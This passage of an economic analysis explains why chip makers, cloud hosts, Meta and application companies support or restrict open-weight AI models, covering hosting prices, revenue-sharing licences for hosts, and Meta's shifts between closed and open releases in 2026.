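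Lambert doubts that the strategy will pay for itself. Training is becoming more complicated, and most of the current enthusiasm is for adapting finished open models to particular tasks. Fewer developers now release base models, the versions that precede the main training in reasoning, so outsiders have fewer good starting points. Lambert thinks open models will most likely serve a different market from closed ones. They would handle repetitive work on private company data, for example, while closed models would still be used in the most valuable areas, such as software engineering and drug discovery. But Lambert notes that few companies have given up on training so far, with Databricks and 01.AI as exceptions.

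The 1.5% figure does not settle this disagreement, because it assumes a fixed cost. Lambert argues that the returns from open models have to keep up with the profits that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from their models, since those profits pay for the next round of training. If the cost of staying close to the best closed models started at $5 billion a year and doubled annually, it would reach $80 billion in the fifth year. To cover that, Nvidia would need about $107 billion of extra sales in that year alone, or 23% of its revenue at the late-2026 rate. However, Nvidia may not need to keep up, because even if Lambert is right about where open models will end up, companies that run specialised models on their own data still need chips.

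### A few large customers

Nvidia's sales remain concentrated. In the quarter to October 2026, the largest cloud and internet companies, which it groups as "hyperscale", accounted for $60.1 billion of data-centre sales, or 52% of its total revenue. In the same quarter a year earlier, four direct customers accounted for 22%, 15%, 13% and 11% of revenue, a combined 61%, according to its filing. These four may not be the companies that use the chips, because Nvidia's direct customers include distributors and manufacturers that assemble servers for others.

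The rest of the data-centre business is growing faster. Sales to smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises rose by 195% in a year to $47.5 billion, which implies their share of data-centre revenue rose from about 31% to 44%. Nvidia wants this shift, but free models may not be the cause. Smaller clouds can rent their machines to OpenAI as easily as to a bank running a downloaded model, and the hyperscale companies also run open models for thousands of small customers. Nvidia's figures do not separate chips that run open models from those that run closed ones.

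Free models can also attract new users who don't buy chips. A small company will often rent a model from a host instead of buying machines, and the host chooses the hardware. Amazon, for example, runs the fastest version of Ergo on chips it designed. If most users of open models went to Amazon, Nvidia would still face one powerful customer with an alternative to its products. Nvidia therefore has the strongest reason to want free models when the companies using them buy their own machines or use smaller clouds that don't design chips.

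### Stakes in closed laboratories

Nvidia also invests in the companies that free models compete with. In the quarter to October 2025, it signed a letter of intent that gave it an opportunity to invest in OpenAI, and in November it agreed to put up to $10 billion into Anthropic, subject to conditions. By August 2026, it had also committed up to $105 billion in credit support connected with an OpenAI campus in Ohio, according to GfxSpeak.

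A modest shareholding should not change Nvidia's incentives much. Suppose the compute seller in Cournot's example owned 10% of the model company, and this did not affect either company's prices. A free model would eliminate the model company's earnings of 1,111, so the compute seller would lose its 10% share, or 111. Its overall gain would fall from 1,389 to 1,278. Even a seller that owned the whole model company would gain 278.

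Credit support is riskier, because Nvidia can lose much more than a share of another company's profits. The $105 billion is a maximum, but it is nearly as much as Nvidia's quarterly revenue. Nvidia can limit such losses. When it guaranteed $860 million of another company's rent in 2025, that company set aside $470 million in advance, and Nvidia kept the right to take over the building or sublet it. The terms in Ohio may differ, but Nvidia now has a substantial reason to hope that OpenAI can pay its bills.

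So Nvidia should want open models that are good enough to attract new customers, but it has less reason to fund one that would ruin OpenAI. Its reported plans fit this. According to 박, Nvidia intends Nemotron 4 to match the world's best open models, not to overtake the best closed ones. But it could also have chosen that goal because overtaking OpenAI would be extremely expensive. In July, Huang wrote that the world needs both open and closed models, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*.

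### Efficient models and the demand for chips

A free model helps Nvidia by removing the developer's mark-up, but many open models are also designed to need less computing. Lightning has 30 billion weights and uses about 3 billion of them for each token. Nvidia advertises that Nemotron 4 Super generates tokens five times faster and that Decision reduces the computing that agents use. Helping customers use fewer chips seems to go against a chip maker's interests.

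Whether more efficient models increase chip use depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices. Suppose a task needs only a fifth of the computing it used to, and its price falls by the same proportion. Customers will then use more chips than before only if they run more than five times as many tasks. Economists measure this response to price as the elasticity of demand. With a constant elasticity of 1.5, total chip use would rise by a factor of about 2.2, while with an elasticity of 0.5 it would fall by more than half.

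Nvidia's sales doubled in a year when efficient open models became widely available, and demand for compute did not fall after DeepSeek released R1. A collapse in chip demand therefore looks unlikely, but the elasticity of demand can't be inferred from this, because closed models also improved and companies built data centres for many other reasons. Also, if Nvidia can sell every chip its suppliers can make, supply limits its revenue, and a change in demand shows up first in prices and waiting lists. Nvidia raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, so it evidently expects demand to keep growing.

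Nvidia may have another reason to accept the risk of making models more efficient. Developers will keep making models cheaper to run whether or not Nvidia helps, but by helping, it can make sure the savings are greatest on its own chips. For example, Nvidia designs its hardware to calculate in NVFP4, a format that uses four bits per weight and shrinks Lightning's weights from 60 gigabytes to about 15.

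### AMD, Intel, Apple and Huawei

Smaller chip makers receive a smaller share of the gain from any free model, so they have less reason to pay for one. AMD and Intel, for example, have released models far smaller than Nemotron 3 Ultra. In 2025 AMD released Instella, a language model with 3 billion weights, together with its data and training code. AMD trained it on 128 of its own chips, which showed potential customers that the chips could be used for this. Intel's Neural Chat, released in 2023, cost even less to make because Intel refined an existing model from Mistral, using Intel processors. Both companies can benefit at lower cost by making sure that other developers' open models run well on their chips.

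Nvidia cannot easily prevent this. Unsloth AI's version of Bolt, for example, uses a file format that also works on Apple's computers. Apple sells whole devices, so it gains when people want a more powerful machine to run a model at home or in the office. In 2024 it released OpenELM, a family of small models with up to 3 billion weights, and software for running and adapting them on its devices. It also benefits from models it did not pay for, as when Meta suggested two expensive Apple computers for running Muse Spark Open.

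Huawei is a greater concern for Nvidia, because it offers a complete alternative in a market that Nvidia has largely lost. In June 2025 it released two of its Pangu models, along with software for running them on its Ascend chips. The larger model has 72 billion weights. Other Chinese developers have worked with Huawei's hardware. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, Huawei had code ready to run it on Ascend chips. In January 2026 Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image-generation model that it had trained entirely on Ascend chips.

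If the best free models run most cheaply on Huawei's chips, every country that adopts the models has a reason to consider the chips. Nvidia would then face its own strategy, with a competitor's hardware as the complement to free models. Huang warned in October 2025 that if American companies withdrew from China, they might be unprepared when Chinese software spread around the world. This argument also supports Nvidia's lobbying for permission to export. Gizmodo interpreted Nemotron partly as an attempt to keep new models suited to Nvidia's chips instead of Chinese ones.

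The danger to Nvidia outside China is still mostly hypothetical. Developers can adapt open weights to different hardware, so a model that runs best on Huawei's Ascend chips can run well on Nvidia's after some work. Huawei would also need to make enough chips to supply foreign buyers. Nvidia has already lost a lot of business within China. Its revenue from customers based there fell from $8.1 billion to $3.0 billion between the autumn quarters of 2024 and 2025, and its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no sales of data-centre processors to China.

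## Why cloud platforms want models they can host

Many companies that use open models rent them from a host instead of buying chips. Hosts charge per token, and they charge more for tokens the model writes than for those it reads. Without good models that it can legally run, a host can only rent out bare machines.

### What a host earns

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and by 5 October ModelIndex.ai's *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 offers for it. The table shows what it would cost, at some of these prices, to have the model read 10 million tokens and write 1 million. The last row gives the cost of the same job on a closed model, Meta's Muse Wonder, at the price listed on 16 October in ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

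| Seller | Reading, per million tokens | Writing, per million tokens | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | $0.652 | $13.00 | $19.52 |
| Decart | $1.80 | $9.00 | $27.00 |
| Together AI | $2.70 | $13.50 | $40.50 |
| Moonshot AI, Amazon Bedrock, Fireworks AI, Baseten | $3.00 | $15.00 | $45.00 |
| Alibaba | $3.45 | $17.25 | $51.75 |
| Muse Wonder (closed) | $4.00 | $20.00 | $60.00 |

Muse Wonder costs a third more than Kimi K3 at Moonshot's price, but it is newer and probably better. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, rates it about level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Meta's cheaper models allow a closer comparison. The day after Muse Spark Open came out, five hosts were selling it for $1.25 and $4.25, the same prices Meta charged for its closed Muse Spark 1.3, so customers then saved nothing by choosing the open model from a host.

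The cheapest offers also save less than they appear to. AI agents often send the same text many times, and hosts charge much less for text they have recently processed. If 9 million of the 10 million tokens in the example are repeats, the job costs $20.70 at Moonshot and $17.70 at Relace, so Relace's discount falls from 57% to 14%.

A host can profit from a model it didn't train, and its profit depends mainly on how well it uses its machines. Suppose it pays $100 an hour for a group of machines that can complete four of these jobs an hour, and it charges $45 a job. When the machines are fully busy, it takes in $180 an hour and makes $80. When they are half busy, it takes in $90 and loses $10. Software that completes eight jobs an hour on the same machines would double the host's revenue at no extra cost.

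But every other host can download the same file. If hosts have similar costs and machines aren't scarce, competition will push the price of a job towards $25, the cost of running it on fully busy machines, and the profit will disappear. Hosting then becomes a commodity, like the model. Hosts therefore try to make their services different. Parasail charged the same as Moonshot for Kimi K3 but produced 235 tokens a second, compared with Moonshot's 43. Fireworks charged 50% more for a US version of its service, and CheaperInference charged about 15% more to keep none of a customer's data.

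### Hosts without a leading model

Fireworks, Together AI and Baseten have no leading model to protect, so they gain whenever customers treat models as interchangeable. Five days after Kimi K3's release, Fireworks AI's *Kimi K3 is competitive with Fable; Kimi K3 + Fable is SoTA* compared it with Anthropic's closed Fable 5 on more than 1,000 tasks. Fireworks reported that a system that sent each task to the better-suited model got 93% right, more than either model alone. It advised customers to split their work between several models instead of picking one. This may be good advice, but Fireworks can also charge for every task that moves from Fable to Kimi K3. Telnyx (2026), a smaller host, likewise told customers that the advantage in AI was moving from the builders of the smartest model to the owners of the infrastructure.

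CoreWeave acted on this interest much earlier. It began as a cryptocurrency miner and moved into renting out its graphics chips. In 2021 the strongest language model, OpenAI's GPT-3, was closed, and a small cloud company could not host it. EleutherAI, a group of volunteer researchers, wanted to build an open equivalent but lacked the machines. CoreWeave supplied 96 Nvidia A100 chips, and in February 2022 EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, a model with 20 billion weights. People could try it on GooseAI, a paid service CoreWeave had launched with a partner, for a week before the weights were available to download.

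CoreWeave could afford this because the model was small. Even at $2 an hour for each chip, running all 96 for three months would have cost only about $400,000. Training a model like Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, costs far more, and a host with a small share of the market would receive little of the benefit. So independent hosts now mostly promote models that others have paid for. CoreWeave's interests have also become more mixed because some of its largest customers have models to protect, although it has none itself. Microsoft provided 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and by September 2025 OpenAI had signed contracts with it worth up to $22.4 billion.

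### Microsoft and Amazon

The large cloud companies also own parts of closed-model developers. In October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, which had agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic by the end of 2024. It sells both Anthropic's Claude models and Kimi K3 on Bedrock.

Whether a cloud company with a stake in a closed developer gains from an open model depends on where customers ran their jobs before. Suppose the cloud company makes $20 on each job it runs, whichever model the customer uses, and owns a quarter of a closed developer that makes $40 on each of its own jobs, so its stake earns it $10 a job. If a customer already on its machines switches from the closed model to a free one, the cloud company loses that $10 and comes out ahead only if the lower price leads the customer to run over 50% more jobs. If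 the customer was running the closed model on a competitor's machines and moves to the cloud company's to run the free one, the cloud company loses $10 a job but gains $20.

The second case has become more common because closed developers no longer depend on one cloud. OpenAI, long tied to Microsoft, signed a $38 billion contract with Amazon in November 2025, and Anthropic's models are available on all three of the largest American clouds. A cloud company that relies on a closed model may have to accept a higher price or let the developer move its work to another cloud. The company can't lose access to weights it has already downloaded, so even an open model that few customers choose helps it negotiate with OpenAI or Anthropic.

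Microsoft offers Kimi K3 without hosting it directly. Customers of its Azure cloud can use the model through Fireworks, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). Fireworks runs the model, and Microsoft keeps the customer. Amazon has gone further by training Ergo, and it has enough customers to recover some of the training cost by hosting the model.

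### Google and Alibaba

Google and Alibaba each own a cloud business, design chips and develop leading models. By Cournot's analysis, such companies have little reason to release a model, and Google's behaviour mostly fits. It keeps its strongest models, the Gemini family, closed and releases the smaller Gemma models. Its cloud business still wants other developers' open models, and Meta offers the weights of Muse Spark Open through Google's cloud as well as Microsoft's and Amazon's. Google also has a stake in Anthropic, a competitor with closed models. Court filings reported in March 2025 put that stake at about 14%.

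Alibaba's strategy is harder to explain because it has released the weights of many Qwen models, often under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets competing clouds sell them without paying Alibaba. It also charges customers to run Qwen on its own cloud. Alibaba may be giving the weights away partly because its cloud is small outside China, where a closed Chinese model would attract few customers. A developer in Brazil who builds a product on free Qwen weights costs Alibaba very little, and may later rent its machines or pay for a stronger model.

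Alibaba has kept some of those stronger models closed. It sold Qwen2.5-Max, from January 2025, and Qwen3-Max, from that September, only as services, while releasing the weights of smaller models from the same families. This resembles Google's division between Gemini and Gemma. But Alibaba still releases strong open models. In October 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026) counted Qwen3.8 among the Chinese open models that beat Meta's at coding.

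Alibaba also hosts Kimi K3, for 15% more than Moonshot charges. The model competes with Alibaba's own Qwen, but Alibaba earns money from running it and can also profit as a part-owner of Moonshot. In 2024, Alibaba disclosed that it had paid about $800 million for roughly 36% of Moonshot, a share that later investors have probably reduced.

### Elastic and Amazon

Developers of free software were complaining about hosts long before Kimi K3. Elastic, for example, developed Elasticsearch, a program for searching large collections of data. It published the code under the Apache 2.0 licence and earned money from support, extra features and hosting. In 2015 Amazon began selling Elasticsearch as a service on its cloud, competing directly with Elastic's hosting business. The licence allowed Amazon to do this without paying Elastic.

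In 2021 Elastic changed the terms for new versions of Elasticsearch. A host could choose between a licence that prohibited it from selling the software as a service and another that required it to publish the code of its entire service. Amazon accepted neither and developed the last version under the old licence into a separate product, OpenSearch. Elastic had stopped Amazon from profiting from its new work, but it now faced a free competitor funded by Amazon. Elastic added an open-source licence again in 2024.

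AI developers are in a stronger position than Elastic in one respect. A host can keep running an old model under its original licence, just as Amazon could keep using the old version of Elasticsearch. But Amazon's programmers could improve Elasticsearch a little at a time, whereas a host that wants a model as good as the next Kimi has to pay for another large training run. Developers can therefore set stricter licence terms for each new model, and hosts will find it expensive to refuse them.

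According to Willison (2026), Moonshot's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 added only one condition to a standard open-source licence. Products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the model's name. Within about a year, Moonshot's licence for K3 kept this condition and added one for companies that host the model.

However, customers can switch away from an AI model more easily than from a search program that holds all their data. A host that dislikes Moonshot's terms can offer customers a different open model, and a very large host can train its own. Amazon may have had several reasons for developing Ergo, but one benefit is that it can sell the model without another developer's permission.

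### The terms for hosts

Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 lets anyone use, alter and sell the model, but it sets a condition for companies that offer "Model as a Service", which means letting customers run or further train the model with meaningful control over what goes into it. Such a company must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using the model commercially if it and its affiliates have more than $20 million in total revenue over any 12 consecutive months.

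The $20 million limit applies to all of a company's revenue, whether or not it relates to Kimi K3, so Amazon would exceed it from retail sales alone. The blog Interconnected called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud company that resells models is above it. Fireworks, for instance, reports $1 billion in annual recurring revenue. A large host also needs the agreement for other commercial uses. Amazon would need it to put Kimi K3 inside a shopping assistant, even though shoppers would never control the model directly.

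Most other users can ignore the condition. A bank of any size can run Kimi K3 for its own staff without signing anything. A software company can build the model into a product if it doesn't also run a large hosting business, though it may have to display the name. Moonshot also exempts companies that only pass requests to a model hosted by somebody else. This exemption may cover Microsoft's arrangement with Fireworks, depending on which company counts as the host.

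The published licence does not set a fee. The newsletter Exploring ChatGPT, citing Reuters, reported that Moonshot was asking for up to 30% of revenue in some agreements, and that the Chinese technology company Chinasoft International had disclosed a revenue-sharing deal. Other hosts' terms are mostly private.

Meta set a similar condition for Muse Spark Open. Riley reports that a host needs a separate agreement with Meta once its gross revenue exceeds $20 million within 12 months. Lambert puts the threshold at $20 million a month, which would exempt more small hosts. Developers who adapt the model or include it in their own software pay nothing, but they must display a "Built with Muse Spark Open" label and may not use the model for military purposes or critical infrastructure. According to Lambert, the terms also cover the model's outputs and models derived from it, so it's unclear whether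 a company can safely train another model on those outputs.

Meta's earlier Llama licences required special permission only from companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which affected a handful of its largest competitors, whereas the new condition affects hosts. Meta did not apply it to Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that it released in August under Apache 2.0, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). People can run a model of that size on their own computers, so there is less hosting revenue for Meta to share in.

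### What a hosting fee does to the price

A revenue share makes the model a cost again. In the earlier example, a host with fully busy machines could complete a job for $25. If it has to pay Moonshot 30% of its revenue, it must charge at least $35.71 to break even. At the full price of $45, it breaks even only if its machines are busy 79% of the time, up from 56% without the fee. Moonshot doesn't pay the fee on its own service, so it can undercut the hosts or collect money from them.

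The prices of Kimi K3 suggest that the fee hasn't stopped competition. Almost twelve weeks after the model's release, 14 of the 26 offers were below Moonshot's price for reading, writing or both. Eight matched it, including Moonshot's own. The lowest price for writing was 40% below Moonshot's. Some of these hosts may be too small to need an agreement, or may have negotiated a lower fee.

Competition over GLM 5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, went further. Its launch price was $1.40 for reading and $4.40 for writing, according to Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.3 (max)*. Less than seven weeks after its release, ModelIndex.ai's *GLM 5.3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 42 offers, and the lowest price for writing was $1.32, 70% below the launch price. Z.ai released earlier GLM models under the MIT licence, which requires no fee from hosts, so lighter terms may explain some of the difference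 from Kimi K3. But Kimi K3 is also extremely large, and fewer companies have the machines to run it, which would limit competition even without a fee.

Launch prices are weaker evidence about the effect of licences. All five hosts of Muse Spark Open charged the same amount on its second day, but this may not be an effect of Meta's terms. *GLM 5.4 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) shows that most hosts of Z.ai's next model also matched the developer's price a day after release. Hosts may copy that price at first and compete later.

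Moonshot and Meta can enforce these conditions more easily against hosts than against other users, because hosts advertise what they sell. But Lambert expects many companies to ignore the Muse licence, and expects Meta to pursue only flagrant violations. No court has yet tested the terms. Some hosts also restrict their customers. Databricks describes the Kimi models it offers as "proprietary" and prohibits customers from using them to develop competing AI. Moonshot's public licence for K3 contains no such prohibition, so a company that downloads the weights has more freedom than one that rents the model from Databricks.

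In Interconnects, Lambert described revenue-sharing licences as experiments in paying for open models that stay close to the best closed ones. These licences could ease the free-rider problem, since the hosts that profit from a model would help fund its successor. But Moonshot can charge a host no more than the extra value Kimi K3 brings it over the next-best free model. If customers would accept GLM 5.3 instead, hosts facing a large fee will promote that model.

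Developers can also earn money from a model by being its only seller before others can host it. When Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 23 October, *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed Moonshot as the only seller. Moonshot charged $2 for input and $10 for output, a third less than it charged for K3. This gave customers of other hosts a reason to switch to Moonshot, even if those hosts paid no fee.

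## Why Meta and application firms want cheap models

A company that builds its product on another company's model depends on that supplier's willingness to keep selling it. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of its direct supply of Claude models to Windsurf, which makes a programming assistant, after reports that OpenAI planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's chief executive complained that the company had less than five days' notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Anthropic's position was reasonable, but Windsurf had to look elsewhere for the same models. A supplier cannot cut off access in this way if the customer has already downloaded the model's weights.

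A supplier can also enter its customer's market. Perplexity built its early AI search engine on OpenAI's models, and in October 2024 OpenAI added web search to ChatGPT. Perplexity has since used open models heavily. It based its own Sonar model on Meta's Llama, and in February 2025 it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to answer questions that are censored in China, then published the retrained model. Perplexity said it couldn't use R1's reasoning until it had dealt with the censorship. With a closed model, it would have had to ask the developer to make such a change.

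Free models also protect application companies from price rises, even companies that never use them. Suppose a company spends $8 a month per user on a closed model. A free one would cost it $5 to run, but the product would be slightly worse and users would pay $4 less for it. The company would therefore switch if the closed model's price rose above $9, so the supplier couldn't charge it $12.

An application company can sincerely want open models while buying closed ones. Palantir, which sells software that connects an organisation's data to AI models, offers models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. When it announced its results in February 2025, its chief executive, Alex Karp, wrote that the commoditization of language models had gone "from theory to fact". Palantir benefits if customers believe this, because they then have more reason to pay for the software around the models.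 ServiceNow, which signed the July 2026 letter on open weights, built its small Apriel 1.5 model from a free one by Mistral. But in January 2026 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it evidently still wanted closed models for some of its work.

Companies that use open-weight models can still depend on the developer's permission. In November 2024 Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors, including Palantir, to use Llama, although its ordinary terms prohibited military uses. The licence for Muse Spark Open also prohibits them. Palantir can keep using the old model, but to use a newer one for military work it needs Meta's permission or a model from another developer.

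### Llama and the argument of 2024

Meta is also an application company, but it can afford to develop the models it needs. Its advertising revenue reached $59.36 billion in one quarter, according to PPC Land. Meta has also learned that depending on a supplier can be expensive. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and Meta estimated that this would reduce its 2022 revenue by about $10 billion.

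Meta released the first LLaMA in February 2023, for researchers only, and the weights leaked within days. In April Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, told investors that Meta had no need to keep its AI tools to itself because it didn't sell cloud computing. He said Meta would do better if the industry standardised on its tools and Meta could use other people's improvements. In July it released Llama 2 for "research and commercial use" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*).

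In July 2024, Zuckerberg set out the full case in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1. He wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so releasing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would for a closed developer. He complained about Apple's rules and fees, and wanted to ensure that Meta would never have to build its products on a competitor's closed model. He also argued that AI was so competitive that opening any one model would give away little advantage.

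Meta's reasons for releasing open models differ from Nvidia's. Meta pays nothing to use its own model whether or not it releases it, so the benefit of release must come from outsiders' improvements, as in Habibi's analysis, or from preventing a competitor from controlling a layer of technology that Meta needs. Zuckerberg's favourite precedent was the Open Compute Project, through which Meta published its server designs. Suppliers adopted them as a standard, and Meta saved billions of dollars. In an April 2024 interview, he suggested that outsiders might likewise find ways to run models 10% more efficiently, which would be worth billions at Meta's level of spending.

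Court filings made public in 2025 showed that Meta did earn some money from access to Llama, through a share of some hosts' revenue. In the same 2024 interview, Zuckerberg refused to promise that Meta would open everything, and said it would keep a model closed if a change in the model's abilities made release irresponsible.

### The closed Muse Spark

By the summer of 2025 Meta's position had worsened. Critics alleged that it had trained Llama 4, released that April, on the answers to benchmark tests. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its co-founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead its AI work, according to *Life After Llama*. At the end of July Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it opened. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with his essay from a year earlier, in which he called open source necessary for a positive AI future.

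On 8 April 2026 Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its reorganised laboratory, but did not release its weights. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) said that the company had built the model for its own products, would let selected partners try it, and hoped to open future versions. Fortune (2026) called the model even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models, since most outside developers could not use it at all.

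Meta's rank alone does not easily explain the closure, since the company was not clearly ahead of anyone. In a second post, also titled *Introducing Muse Spark*, it admitted that the model had gaps in programming and in long tasks for AI agents. The Next Web (2026) took the closure as a sign that Meta wanted to keep its technical advances from competitors and felt it had less room for setbacks in the race. Meta did have advances to protect, since it reported that its new training methods matched its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computing power. If Meta had published the weights, competitors could have studied the design and trained their own models on the outputs, though the weights would not have fully revealed the training methods.

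Meta's capital spending also rose, from about $28 billion in 2023 to $72 billion in 2025, and AlgeriaTech's *The Company That Championed Open Source Just Changed Course* gave a projection of $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026. The midpoint is roughly half of a year's advertising revenue for Meta at the quarterly rate above. Much of the equipment this buys also serves Facebook and Instagram, but spending on that scale makes selling access to a model more tempting.

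According to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* (2026), Meta had declined to release the weights because of safety concerns. Neither of Meta's launch posts gave this reason, but its own tests made it plausible. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, rated the chemical and biological risk as "high" before safeguards, because Meta could not rule out that the model would materially help someone cause serious harm. With safeguards in place, Meta judged the remaining risk acceptable for use in its own assistant.

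Some of those safeguards work only if Meta runs the model. Meta trained Muse Spark to refuse dangerous requests, which is a property of the weights, but it also relied on systems that detect persistent misuse and monitor users over long periods. Anyone who downloads the weights can run them without those systems, so the same approval could not simply carry over to an open release.

It is less clear how much harm Meta prevented by keeping the model closed. On Meta's tests of the main obstacles to a chemical attack, Muse Spark scored 66.7 and the best of three unnamed open models scored 53.3. On the biological version, the same open model scored 56.3 and Muse Spark scored 50.0. At least on these measures, a determined attacker already had an alternative of similar strength.

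### Paid access and the return to open weights

Meta started charging outside developers on 9 July 2026, when it released Muse Spark 1.1. It had never done so before (Polinder, 2026, *Meta releases Muse Spark 1.1 agentic AI model*). The price was $1.25 per million tokens read and $4.25 per million written, while some leading closed models cost $25 to $50 per million written. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported that Zuckerberg called other labs' pricing "very extreme".

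In 2024 Zuckerberg argued that Meta could release its models openly because it did not sell access to them. Meta later began selling access, but the sales still mattered little beside advertising. A job that reads 10 million tokens and writes 1 million costs $16.75 at Meta's prices, and Meta would have to sell about 35 million such jobs every quarter to earn 1% of its quarterly advertising revenue. According to prices that Willison (2026) listed on 5 August, Meta offered the same job on version 1.2 for $1.20 to customers who let it use their data to improve its products. This 93% discount suggests that Meta valued the data, or a larger user base, far more than the fees.

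On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, its first open model in more than a year, and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2 as well. Zuckerberg announced in an essay published the same day, *The Future is for Everyone*, that Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) reported that Meta trained Glimmer on data produced by the closed Muse Spark models.

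Since April, customers had gained access to a very strong downloadable model, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. Constellation Research, in *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, thought Meta had responded to the rising cost of running AI and businesses' desire to control their models. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, suggested that Meta wanted to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models had fallen short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic.

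Meta kept some of its later models closed. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights. On 12 October it launched two closed models, Muse Wonder and the more capable Muse Wonder Full. It offered Muse Wonder through its paid service and its programming tool, Muse Code, but limited Muse Wonder Full to Muse Code subscribers (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, which uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token.

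| Date in 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | Closed |
| 9 July | Muse Spark 1.1 | Closed |
| Early August | Muse Spark 1.2 | Closed at first |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | Open |
| 2 September | Muse Spark 1.3 | Closed |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full | Closed |
| 15 October | Muse Spark Open (a version of 1.2) | Open, with commercial limits |

Fried (2026) reports in *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic* that Meta would not say whether it planned to open any of the Wonder models, although Wang said the company was "still committed to open source". Meta had shown no sign of opening them by early December. On 3 December, Raschka ranked Amazon's Ergo as the strongest American open-weight model, but Wonder would probably have ranked first if its weights had been available.

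European law does little to explain these choices. The Next Web's *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* pointed out that the AI Act's exemption for open models doesn't cover models that the law classes as posing systemic risk, or those whose licences limit the number of users. Meta could not have expected to save much paperwork by publishing a model as large as Muse Spark Open on restricted terms.

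### Does Meta open models when it is behind?

Meta's rank among its rivals doesn't predict much about whether it will open a model. Meta was behind in April 2026, when it kept Muse Spark closed, and still behind in August, when it promised to open Muse Spark 1.2. This weakens the popular explanation that Meta supports openness only when it is losing, because a company without the best model gives up little by releasing it and hurts competitors who charge for theirs.

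Habibi argues that a developer's lead over the best free model matters, rather than its position among closed ones. By October 2026, several Chinese open models beat Muse Spark 1.2 at programming. But Lambert rated Muse Wonder about level with GPT-6 Astra, and even on 3 December the best free model had only reached the level of the closed models of early September. Meta charged $60 for a job on Muse Wonder that cost $16.75 on Muse Spark 1.3. It opened Muse Spark 1.2, which customers could easily replace, but not Muse Wonder, for which it could charge more.

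But this does not explain why Meta released Llama 3.1 in 2024. Meta described it as competitive with the best closed models, and it was probably the strongest free model when it came out. By Habibi's reasoning, that lead should have made Meta more reluctant to release it. The obvious difference is that in 2024 Meta had no paid service that an open release could harm. Zuckerberg said so at the time, and Meta's behaviour since then suggests he meant it.

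The timing in October also fits this. Meta opened version 1.2 about ten weeks after launching it, and only after it had something better to sell. In his August essay, Zuckerberg wrote that even a two-month lead over competitors was "incredibly valuable", which seems to conflict with his 2024 claim that opening a model gives away little. Delaying the release would reconcile the two, because Meta could profit from its lead first and publish the model after it had lost most of its value. Meta has not said this is its policy, and the extra safety training may also have taken several weeks.

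The economics of complements still explains why Meta releases anything. Muse Spark Open competes directly with Meta's own Muse Spark 1.3, which uses the same base model and which Meta was selling at the same price as the hosts, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026). A company that depended on those fees would probably not have published the open model. Meta earns far more when people and businesses spend time on its apps. In the essay, Zuckerberg predicted that AI would let many more people start businesses, and new small businesses are the kind of customers that buy ads on Instagram. PPC Land counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the essay and none of the word "advertising".

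Both explanations can therefore be right. Advertising makes Meta willing to give up the income from a model, but it would have to give up more when its model is better than the free ones. A clearer test will come when free models catch up with Muse Wonder. If Meta still keeps it closed, that will suggest that protecting the paid service has become more important to Meta than cheap models.

### Zuckerberg's safety argument and the replies

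Zuckerberg argues that openness makes AI safer because it spreads power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he says, that person could win in court even when they were wrong, but if everybody had one, trials would be fairer than they are now. He similarly argues that a single owner of an extremely capable hacking model could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, they would use it to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. He also repeats a point he made in 2024, that police forces and armies could run the same models on more computers than criminals can.

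Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course is for a few laboratories to build powerful models and keep them for themselves. In his view, no one can design a single AI that is good for all of humanity, because people's values conflict. He prefers many AI systems that serve different people and keep one another in check.

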